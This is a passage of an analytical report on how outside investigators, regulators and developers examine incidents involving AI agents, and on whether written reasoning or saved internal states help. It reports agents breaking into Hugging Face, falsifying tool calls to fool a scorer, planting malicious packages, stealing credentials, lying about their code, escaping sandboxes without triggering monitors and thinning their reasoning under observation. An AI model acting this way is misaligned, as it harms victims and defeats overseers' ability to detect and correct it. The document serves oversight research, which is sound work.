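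OpenAI's influence came from controlling access and would have been the same if METR had paid for everything, so the free credits are a weaker objection than they may seem. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free computing. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could have paid the $400,000 itself. But it could not have bought the transcripts elsewhere, or a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first interfered with METR's analysis of hacking.

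The findings are evidence against a cover-up. The falsified tool calls were embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR discovered them in data that OpenAI had supplied during a visit it didn't have to offer. In October, METR published another unwelcome report, on new weaknesses that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring. It seems fair to trust the August report's account of what happened, but not to assume that there were no problems outside the seven questions it covered.

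Refusing to take part would have made sense if it could have got METR better terms. METR had some leverage because OpenAI had already announced that they would work together. But if refusing had failed, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

### Longer access at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is broader. In July, the two were discussing a review with access to transcripts and the ability to run the models involved, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The agreement Anthropic announced in September lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It also covers transcripts from before and after the incidents.

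On 15 October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They received company computers, office space and internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, could redact anything that wasn't public.

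Anthropic can withhold customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. These exceptions matter little for the four Claude incidents, which happened in tests, but they could matter a great deal if an agent caused harm while working for a customer, because the transcript would be mostly customer data. Legal privilege could also become a problem if a company's lawyers ran its internal investigation.

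METR is the only organisation with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The article also reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach and that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

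Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people can't audit a frontier lab. The six can't read Anthropic's whole archive, but they could study the few runs behind the Claude incidents closely and use AI to search for similar cases. The more important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can let METR's access lapse.

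It is too early to say how well this works for incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. As of 23 November, its list of publications had no report on the Claude incidents, but the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so a report may exist that isn't listed. The arrangement will be tested most when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

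### Investigating from public traces

Outside investigators can sometimes start without permission. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigates agents using the traces they leave in public. Developers can't choose the questions or redact the findings in such work, but investigators may be unable to identify the model or its operator.

The 2026 incidents show how much an investigator can learn from such traces. While the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI was online, anyone could have examined it, and bystanders could read the malicious code that an agent offered to a GitHub project. From those records, an investigator could establish what the code did and which account submitted it, but not that the agent believed, or claimed to believe, that it was in a simulation. Even Hugging Face, which had its own server logs, didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it first published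 a report of the attack.

Guessing the model from its writing style is risky, because people and other models can write the same way, and one agent program can run on many models. Public traces are more useful for finding incidents that no company has disclosed. An investigator who finds one can ask the likely developers to search their transcripts for the account name or a distinctive line of code, and to preserve any matching runs. If a developer finds a match, the investigator no longer has to guess the model, but if every developer reports finding nothing, the investigator can't verify those reports.

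### When records leave the company

Every outsider who holds a copy of a transcript is another target for thieves. On 31 August 2026, five days after publishing its report on OpenAI, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. A stolen key for public models is much less serious than a stolen archive of transcripts, but METR was assessing its own incidents, and outside investigations are supposed to improve on that kind of evidence.

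The safest arrangement is for investigators to read transcripts on the company's machines, as METR did at OpenAI and can do with its Anthropic computers. This arrangement made METR's work at OpenAI harder. When METR added an episode to its report after leaving, it could no longer check whether the agent had gone through with a risky experiment. It also lost track of which agent had written one piece of reasoning, and had not collected similar examples it had seen. Working on a company's machines may also let the company see what investigators search for, which could warn it about an unwelcome finding before they finish.

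Investigators can reduce these problems without taking copies of the transcripts. They could record the hash of every transcript they rely on, and the agreement could guarantee them a return visit to check details before publication. If they need copies, the company can redact them first.

### Who can demand transcripts

Unlike METR, which had to wait for an invitation, some authorities can investigate without one. Their powers come from laws that mostly predate AI agents, so each law covers only some incidents.

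| Authority | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information it needs to check whether developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act | The Act exempts much research and testing before a model's release |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU data protection authorities | Personal data, and other information they need for their work | The case has to concern data protection |
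| Police and prosecutors | Relevant records, with a warrant or subpoena | They need to be investigating a possible crime |
| Courts in civil cases | Records relevant to the dispute | Somebody has to sue |
| California's emergency services office | Reports of critical safety incidents | A report doesn't have to include transcripts |

Criminal investigators may be the most likely to get transcripts after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. But these investigators have to decide whether somebody committed a crime, so they may have little interest in whether a model's training made it reckless. They may also keep what they learn confidential for years.

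The European Commission's powers are better suited to this problem. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for withholding information or supplying incomplete or misleading answers. If documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, which METR couldn't do with the main model at OpenAI.

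The exemption for research could still keep the most important transcripts from investigators. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply to tests of a research model that it never meant to release. The Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, took part in the same attack. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system in its intended use. An agent's escape from a closed test doesn't fit that well.

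An authority that obtains the transcripts will also need people who can analyse them. The OpenAI inquiry needed three specialists and $400,000 of computing to examine less than a week of agents' activity. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and METR already has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Experts appointed this way would have a legal right to the access they need, and the company under investigation couldn't set their questions.

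## What could still be established without a written plan

The usefulness of a legal right to every transcript depends on what the transcripts contain. Suppose two companies run otherwise identical agents on the same tasks, and their real-time monitors catch the same harmful runs. The first company's agents write out their plans, while the second's hold latent plans, so the second company's transcripts contain no reasoning. The plan log's value as evidence is whatever the first company can establish afterwards that the second can't.

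It is artificial to assume that detection works equally well with or without a written plan, because many real monitors read the agent's reasoning. But oversight involves more than detection. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats investigating incidents as a separate task from auditing models before release and monitoring them in use.

### What the action record would preserve

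The table sorts findings that Anthropic, METR and AISI (2026) published about the 2026 incidents by the part of the transcript that supports them.

| Incident | What the action record would show | What rested on reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | The break-in, stolen credentials, downloads and order of events; more than 70,000 messages and files between agents | That agents recognised the attack as out of scope; why individual agents joined; that a few considered warning a human |
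| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | The hunt for an email account, the malicious package, the stolen credentials and the entry into a database | That the model suspected the internet was real, then dismissed the idea one step later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 actions against the intended target, then an attack on a company with nearly the same name; bulk downloads and a deleted account | That the model recognised a real website and assumed it was part of the exercise |
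| Internal research model | Tests of the internet connection, a scan of neighbouring machines, break-ins and a sudden stop | That the model took the neighbours for other competitors' targets, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A mistake that cut off the target, eight attempts to give up, then administrator access to a stranger's machine | That the model briefly suspected the machines had nothing to do with the exercise |
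| Mythos 5 and the GitHub project | Malicious code, fake accounts and a false denial | That the model ruled out real-world harm early on, and later wrote that the consequences were genuine |

The middle column covers most of what a victim would want to know and is enough for much official reporting. For example, AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in its tests to Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Investigators can make such a count from commands and results.

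Evidence of some motives would also survive, because the OpenAI agents had to explain themselves to each other, which an agent working alone would not have to do. When one agent announced a way to falsify tool calls, another asked on the message board whether it could fake the output of a successful attack, and the developers of the technique replied that it could. These messages are actions, so they would be in the action record, and they make the purpose of the falsification fairly clear.

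Investigators can also detect lies by comparing an agent's statements with what it had already written or read. The agent in AISI's test denied that its code was malicious, but the malware was in its own earlier tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone, but its transcript shows a web page and no such sighting. Without a written plan, a deception that the agent considered but didn't attempt would leave no trace. For example, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes AISI's finding that the agent in the GitHub attack considered adopting a fresh identity.

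The action record is least helpful when an agent stops or undoes something. One of the OpenAI agents, known as 49903, thought of planting scripts that would detect when the scorer was running and report to the message board. It set one up for its own task, then deleted it minutes before submitting. From the actions alone, the deletion looks like a change of heart or an attempt to cover its tracks. In its reasoning, the agent had no moral objection to the script but had estimated that it was more likely to ruin its own score than to help.

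Investigators could make the same kind of mistake about the research model's sudden stop by attributing it to a lost connection or an exhausted budget. The model wrote that it had recognised a real company, and Anthropic has some evidence that such statements affected what the model did. It restarted the model at that point and supplied the opening of its next piece of reasoning. The model backed off in every rerun when the opening stated that the situation was real, in 14% of reruns when the opening was neutral, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated. The experiment shows that written reasoning can change what the model does, but not that it was decisive in the original run.

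The motive for the Hugging Face attack is a larger example. METR, which had the agents' reasoning and message board, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their tasks were impossible. In August, Transformer described the agents as breaking in to obtain the answers to their test, which is the natural conclusion when agents steal credentials and download private datasets. The difference affects the fix, because a company worried about stolen answers would secure them, and that would do little about agents with impossible tasks that are trying to fool a scorer.

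For Opus 4.6, the evidence in the model's favour is mostly in its actions. It had accidentally given its target another machine's network address, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times over the run. Anthropic says it is less concerned about this incident than the others largely because of those attempts. They would appear in the transcript even if the model had written down none of its reasoning.

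### One monitor, with and without the reasoning

Anthropic's monitor for stored transcripts flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

In the internal research model's run, by contrast, the monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or tool results, so it would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't put the harm into words.

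These results are compatible because one model's actions were more ambiguous than the other's. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry and used credentials stolen from people who installed it. Those actions look harmful without any commentary, but the monitor accepted an excuse in the model's reasoning. The research model was breaking into machines as part of a hacking exercise, and little in the output showed who owned them. Its reasoning revealed that one of the owners was a real company. Reasoning text therefore tends to help a monitor when the actions look innocent, and to mislead it when the actions look harmful but the text excuses them.

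That account is based on two transcripts and one monitor, but an earlier experiment found similar results. In 2025, Benjamin Arnav and colleagues told models to carry out harmful side tasks while solving coding problems. Reading the models' reasoning helped monitors catch subtle sabotage but made them worse at catching obvious sabotage, where misleading justifications sometimes caused them to miss it. The best monitor scored the reasoning and the actions separately and combined the scores.

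A company with complete transcripts can copy this design by running one search over the actions and another over the whole transcript, then having people check anything either search flags. That would have caught both Claude incidents. If each search flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts, the two together will flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. A company whose agents hold latent plans can run only the search over actions, which missed the research model.

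### How much reasoning adds in larger studies

In other tests, the benefit ranges from very large to almost nothing.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported one of the largest benefits of monitoring a model's reasoning. They studied a model that had learned during training to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making the program exit before the tests ran. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor given only its actions.

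Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. It is much broader, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations change a detail of the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell when the change influenced the answer. Others test whether it can tell which method the model used, or whether the result has some hidden property, such as a deliberate flaw. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with shares of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that could read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

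The benefit of reading an agent's reasoning depends heavily on the model. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested agents that tried to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, but the effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests this may be because it had only summaries of Sonnet 4.5's reasoning, or because monitors caught that model very often even without them. If the summaries are the reason, a company that stores only summaries may lose much of the benefit of a plan log.

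*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helped monitoring when the agent mentioned its side task there but left no corresponding evidence in its tool calls. The paper's main monitors still use only actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass their internal states through the same layers several times before producing each token. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more loops led to a shorter answer that no longer mentioned a cue from the prompt, although the reasoning still did. However, a final answer contains far less evidence than 1,900 commands and their results, so these findings probably overstate what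 investigators of a long cyberattack would lose without a written plan.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how much better monitoring works when the monitor sees a model's reasoning rather than only its actions, and that they reconsider how much priority to give to preserving that reasoning if the gap shrinks. This comparison is a sensible way to decide what a monitor should read, but it's too narrow for deciding whether to keep plan logs, because none of these studies measured whether people could explain an incident after finding it.

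### Actions and reasoning are both becoming less revealing

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's measurements of how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this may also be able to work out a fair amount of a plan without writing it down, although planning a cyberattack requires keeping track of results that arrive over many hours.

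AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with 32% for another recent model, which AISI calls DERWENT, and less than 15% for earlier models. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, so if it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

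These results weaken the case for relying on actions alone, but they don't show that reasoning would supply the missing evidence. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. A plan log can therefore become less informative even if developers keep storing all of it.

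Without a written plan, an agent's reasoning can still be useful in serious cases. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra agents' reasoning remained transparent when they tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work.

### An example with equal real-time monitoring

Suppose agents cause harm in 100 runs, and real-time monitoring catches 60 of them whether or not the agents write out their plans. A later rescan finds 20 of the remaining 40 if it can read plan logs, and 8 if it can't. In total, 80 of the harmful runs are caught with plan logs and 68 without them.

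The gap depends on four quantities:

gap = (1 − *r*) × *k* × (*p* − *a*)

Here *r* is the share of runs that real-time monitoring catches, and *k* is the share of the missed runs that the company still stores and searches. The rescan finds a share *p* of those runs with plan logs and a share *a* without them. In the example, the gap is 0.4 × 1 × 0.3, or 12 percentage points. All of these figures are invented, so they're worth changing.

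| Change to the example | Total with plans | Total without plans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Real-time monitoring catches 95% | 97.5% | 96% | 1.5 points |
| The company has deleted half the missed transcripts | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Actions reveal as much as plans (50% in both cases) | 80% | 80% | None |
| Nobody rescans | 60% | 60% | None |
| Plans mislead the rescan, so that it finds only 10% | 64% | 68% | −4 points |

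The most doubtful assumption is that plans raise the rescan's success from 20% to 50%. METR's result for GPT-5 would support an even bigger increase, its result for Sonnet 4.5 a much smaller one, and the Mythos 5 case a decrease. None of these results is specific to the runs the rescan would cover. If the real-time monitor reads reasoning, it will already have caught the agents that openly wrote about doing harm, leaving the runs whose reasoning looked innocent. Rereading that reasoning with the same question may add little. The 50% is plausible mainly when the rescan uses a new question or a monitor that is less easily persuaded.

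Better monitors could also recover more from records that lack a written plan. In METR's tests of monitors that couldn't see the agent's reasoning, an agent's chance of completing its side task undetected seemed to depend on how capable the agent and monitor were relative to each other, measured by the length of task each could complete. An old action record doesn't get harder to read as monitors improve, so a much more capable monitor might eventually find as much in it as in the full transcript, provided the deciding fact is in the actions.

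Counting detected runs also doesn't show how many of them investigators can explain. Suppose investigators can identify the cause in half of the detected runs with plan logs, and in a quarter without them. If they detect 80 runs with logs and 68 without, they would explain 40 and 17. With perfect real-time monitoring, they would detect all 100 runs either way, but would still explain 50 with logs and 25 without. So the gap in explanation can persist even when there is no gap in detection, and it may well be the larger loss. Nobody has measured these rates, and doing so would be hard because investigators rarely learn the true cause of an incident from another source.

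Experiments could recover some of that loss. Anthropic changed the transcript, counted what Opus 4.7 did next, and found that a notice about permission restrained the model but proof of a real business didn't. This method would also work on a model that wrote no reasoning. But Opus 4.7 had written that the site was real, which gave Anthropic a reason to test permission separately from realism. Without the plan log, investigators would have had to guess what to change and which of more than 2,000 actions to start from.

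### Whether extra text can only help

Having plan logs may make someone worse off, even though a common reply to all doubts about them is that a reviewer who distrusts them can ignore them. That reply has support from a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which shows that evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if it takes no resources to obtain and the decision-maker weighs it correctly. But plan logs take some resources to keep, and reviewers don't always weigh them correctly.

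Anthropic's monitor was free to disregard what Mythos 5 wrote but didn't, and people may do no better. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies review code that agents write. The researchers warn that even skilled reviewers tend to accept an agent's stated intent when they receive its explanation with the code. The analysis applied methods from industries such as aviation to companies' public statements and didn't test reviewers, but Anthropic's misjudgement in July was of this kind.

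Reading the actions first helps more if software hides the reasoning until the reviewer has saved a provisional finding. The reviewer can then open the plan log and record what changed in the finding and why. A second reviewer can check that record, though a convincing excuse in the log could still mislead either of them.

Cost is a weaker objection. If reasoning makes up half of the text, leaving it out would halve the earlier estimate of $460,000 for having a model read 9.2 million transcripts. But a company can save that money without deleting anything, by searching the actions first and opening the reasoning only for runs that need it. This approach would miss runs like the research model's, which is a reason to include the reasoning in the first search for the agents that could do the most damage.

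The privacy objection is stronger for some agents than for others. Much of the personal data in a transcript is in the tool results, so deleting the plan log while keeping someone's emails does little to protect that person. But an agent's reasoning can also contain guesses that appear nowhere else. An agent sorting a manager's calendar might write that an employee's weekly appointments suggest cancer treatment, then move a meeting. That guess, which might be wrong, would appear only in the plan log. If an assistant handles this sort of material and can't do much harm, a company could reasonably decide not to keep its plan log.

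The reply therefore holds when reviewers can disregard the text and storing it harms nobody. Most tests of dangerous abilities meet these conditions, but much less ordinary office work does.

### The case for judging by actions

A more fundamental objection is that accountability should rest on what an agent did, whatever it wrote. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials regardless of whether the agents were looking for answers or information about a scorer. And since an AI model can't pay compensation or go to prison, the companies that trained it, gave it access and monitored it should be held responsible.

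Stated motives are also poor evidence of wrongdoing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models called their cheating wrong in fewer than half of cases when AISI asked them about it. Even when they acknowledged what they had done, they often presented it as permitted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5 could make monitoring harder.

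If an incident looks like an honest mistake because the model wrote that it believed everything was simulated, the developer benefits from having models that write such things. Even without planning to, a company might be slower to fix a habit that makes its incidents look better. Judging incidents by the model's actions removes this benefit.

These arguments are right about liability. A plan log shouldn't reduce what a company owes to the people its agent harmed. Investigators should use the action record to establish what the agent accessed and damaged, preferably checking it against the victim's own logs. A company that loses its plan logs could still meet its obligations.

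But accountability includes preventing the next incident as well as compensating for the last one, and a company can't prevent it well without knowing whether its agent misunderstood the rules or disregarded them. Even the brakes comparison supports keeping evidence of causes, since engineers take failed brakes apart because replacing a worn pad won't help if the design was faulty. Faithfulness research gives good reasons to test what a model wrote before relying on it, but even a doubtful lead can still help investigators who would otherwise have none.

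Plan logs can also affect who gets blamed. In the hypothetical case of the "legal-hold" folder, a company with only the action record might conclude that the folder's name was unclear and discipline the employee who chose it. With the plan log, the company would see that the agent had understood the name, clear the employee, and look instead at whoever gave the agent permission to delete protected files.

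## Whether saved internal states could replace a written plan

If the agent that deleted the "legal-hold" folder had a latent plan, it would have computed that plan as numbers in its internal states. A company could save those numbers instead of a written plan, or save what it needs to recompute them. Either record would help the employee who named the folder only if someone could interpret the numbers.

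### How a model reasons without words

An ordinary language model passes numbers through a stack of layers, and the last layer yields the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* says current frontier models have around 100 layers. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and start again at the first layer with that text in its input. A chain of thought is useful evidence partly because the model needs it for hard problems.

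A model can reason without writing out its steps if a developer feeds the state from its last layer back in as the next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta did this in December 2024 with a method called Coconut, using GPT-2, a small, old model. On a logic test that required planning ahead, Coconut got 97% of the answers right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with written reasoning. On school maths problems, Coconut got 34% right and written reasoning got 43%, but Coconut needed about 8 steps per problem instead of 25.

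The other method is to repeat some layers before the model produces each token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, traces the idea to the 2018 Universal Transformer. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, runs each token through the same 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro runs each token through 48 layers four times. These looped models still write a token after the last pass, so they can write a chain of thought, but they do more of their computation between tokens.

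The benefits of looping vary. According to Raschka, it mainly saves memory for the weights, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much calculation as running 44 separate layers. A 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions also saves calculation by repeating layers only for some tokens. In its tests, an ordinary model did best at the smallest size, but the looped design often did better at larger sizes. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added too little to be worthwhile.

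It isn't certain that any leading system works this way. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) describes a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the report. Raschka considers the report highly likely to be true but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's calculation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which could also be true of a model that used additional ordinary layers instead of looping.

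Astra still writes a long chain of thought before each response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but it is less likely to contain incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything. Architecture is not among these reasons, so if Pachocki is right, plan logs could lose value even if nobody adopts looping.

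Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. One suggested measure is opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through readable text. This figure would help anyone who relies on plan logs, because it indicates the most that the logs could be missing from a plan at any one step.

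Some designs hide text from the model but still allow it to be kept as evidence. Kahn mentions a technique called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but drops many of the tokens in between. The software could save those tokens before dropping them.

### Saving the states themselves

A state of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up about 16 kilobytes, or about 4,000 times as much space as a 4-byte text token. But one latent step may replace several tokens. If it replaces three, as in Coconut's maths test, the ratio falls to about 1,400.

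Storing text is cheap, but storing 1,000 times as much data would be expensive. The table applies the earlier storage price to 481 million transcripts, each with 25,000 tokens of reasoning.

| What the company stores | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning as text | 48 TB | $1,100 |
| One state per token | 197,000 TB | $4.5 million |
| One state for every three tokens | 66,000 TB | $1.5 million |
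| One state for every ten tokens | 20,000 TB | $450,000 |

These figures cover a single layer, and saving 100 layers would cost 100 times as much. Even a large developer would probably not save that much for every run, but it could easily do so for its most dangerous tests. A run with a million latent steps produces only 16 gigabytes per layer, which costs less than 40 cents a month to store.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that developers rarely save these internal states, and they list the key-value cache among the evidence that disappears quickly. This cache holds the results that the model has calculated for earlier tokens. The model uses them to produce the next token, so a single saved state is not enough to restart it in the middle of a run.

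Saving the internal states matters most for a model like Coconut, which feeds them back in as input. Anyone who has those states, the rest of the input and the weights can recompute the other layers' states and the cache.

### Recomputing the states later

A company can avoid most of the storage by keeping the inputs and the model, then recalculating the states when an investigator asks for them. A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes 2 terabytes, which costs about $46 a month to store. Models in training keep changing, so a developer would need to keep the exact version used in each run. Keeping 1,000 versions would cost about $46,000 a month, and each would be another valuable file to protect from theft.

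If the model wrote text, recalculating its internal states tolerates small numerical errors fairly well. Investigators feed the saved transcript, including every token the model produced, back into the model and record the states as it processes the text. Small numerical errors will occur, but they can't change the next token, because it comes from the transcript.

When a model feeds its internal states back in as input, there is no written transcript to keep a recalculation of its plan accurate. A small error in one state becomes part of the next input, and after thousands of steps the recalculated plan could differ from the original.

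Such errors arise because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. The order can change with the chip, the software and even the number of other requests the server is handling.

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times with the temperature at zero, which should remove chance from the choice of words. The model produced 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. The answers differed mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. After He rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were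 the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original.

Reproducible inference is possible, but a developer has to turn it on before the incident. Without it, an agent's output can depend on which other requests shared its server, and investigators could hardly reconstruct that seven months later.

A developer can also save a small fingerprint of the states and use it to check a later recalculation. TOPLOC, a method published in 2025 by Jack Min Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect, another AI company, needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the states would take. It tolerates small differences between chips, but in their tests it always detected a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. Investigators could use such a fingerprint to tell that a recalculation had gone wrong, but not to recover the original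 states.

A company that rents its model cannot do any of this alone, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that no standard procedure exists for getting such evidence from a provider. Even the developer may lose the ability to do it. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but METR could still read what the agents had written. If the agents had planned in internal states, METR would have had no model to recalculate them with.

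### Turning states into words

The simplest reading tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on states with known labels. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests. At that setting, an archive of 100,000 harmless responses would produce 1,000 false alarms. An investigator also couldn't use a deception probe to find out what the agent was trying to achieve.

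Another method, Anthropic's template lens (T-lens), compares a new state with the average state that comes just before a particular word, such as "probably", in a large collection of text. It gives that single word a score based on how closely the two states match.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a state and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state resemble the original. The idea is that a description has to contain much of what is in the state if the second copy can rebuild it. The score is:

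share explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the states)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well and still contain false claims. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86%, up from 83% before the main stage of training. But NLAs made false claims about the text the model had been reading, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a famous chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

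Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could count these inventions because they could check them against the text. They have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims an investigator wants. The less a model writes down, the harder it is to detect invented claims in an NLA's output.

Asking a tool direct questions about an internal state can produce unreliable answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained activation oracles, which are models that answer such questions. Simple rewording changed the oracles' scores by about 10%. On a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

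The choice of layer also matters. The researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned this motive. Those from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the motive. A company that saves internal states from only one layer would have to guess which layer an investigator will need.

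### What the tools added to the Claude investigation

Anthropic used the T-lens and NLAs on the Mythos 5 run, in which the model repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated. In the T-lens results, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. The NLA results look more striking. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, the NLA described something as real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA described the page as real.

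The difference in the T-lens scores is small, and Anthropic reported no comparison rate for the 44 actions. The word "real" is also ambiguous, because a description of a "real" payment page loading might mean only that the page worked.

Anthropic also applied NLAs to answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out a more innocent possibility, that the model was writing an argument for continuing and the NLA described that text.

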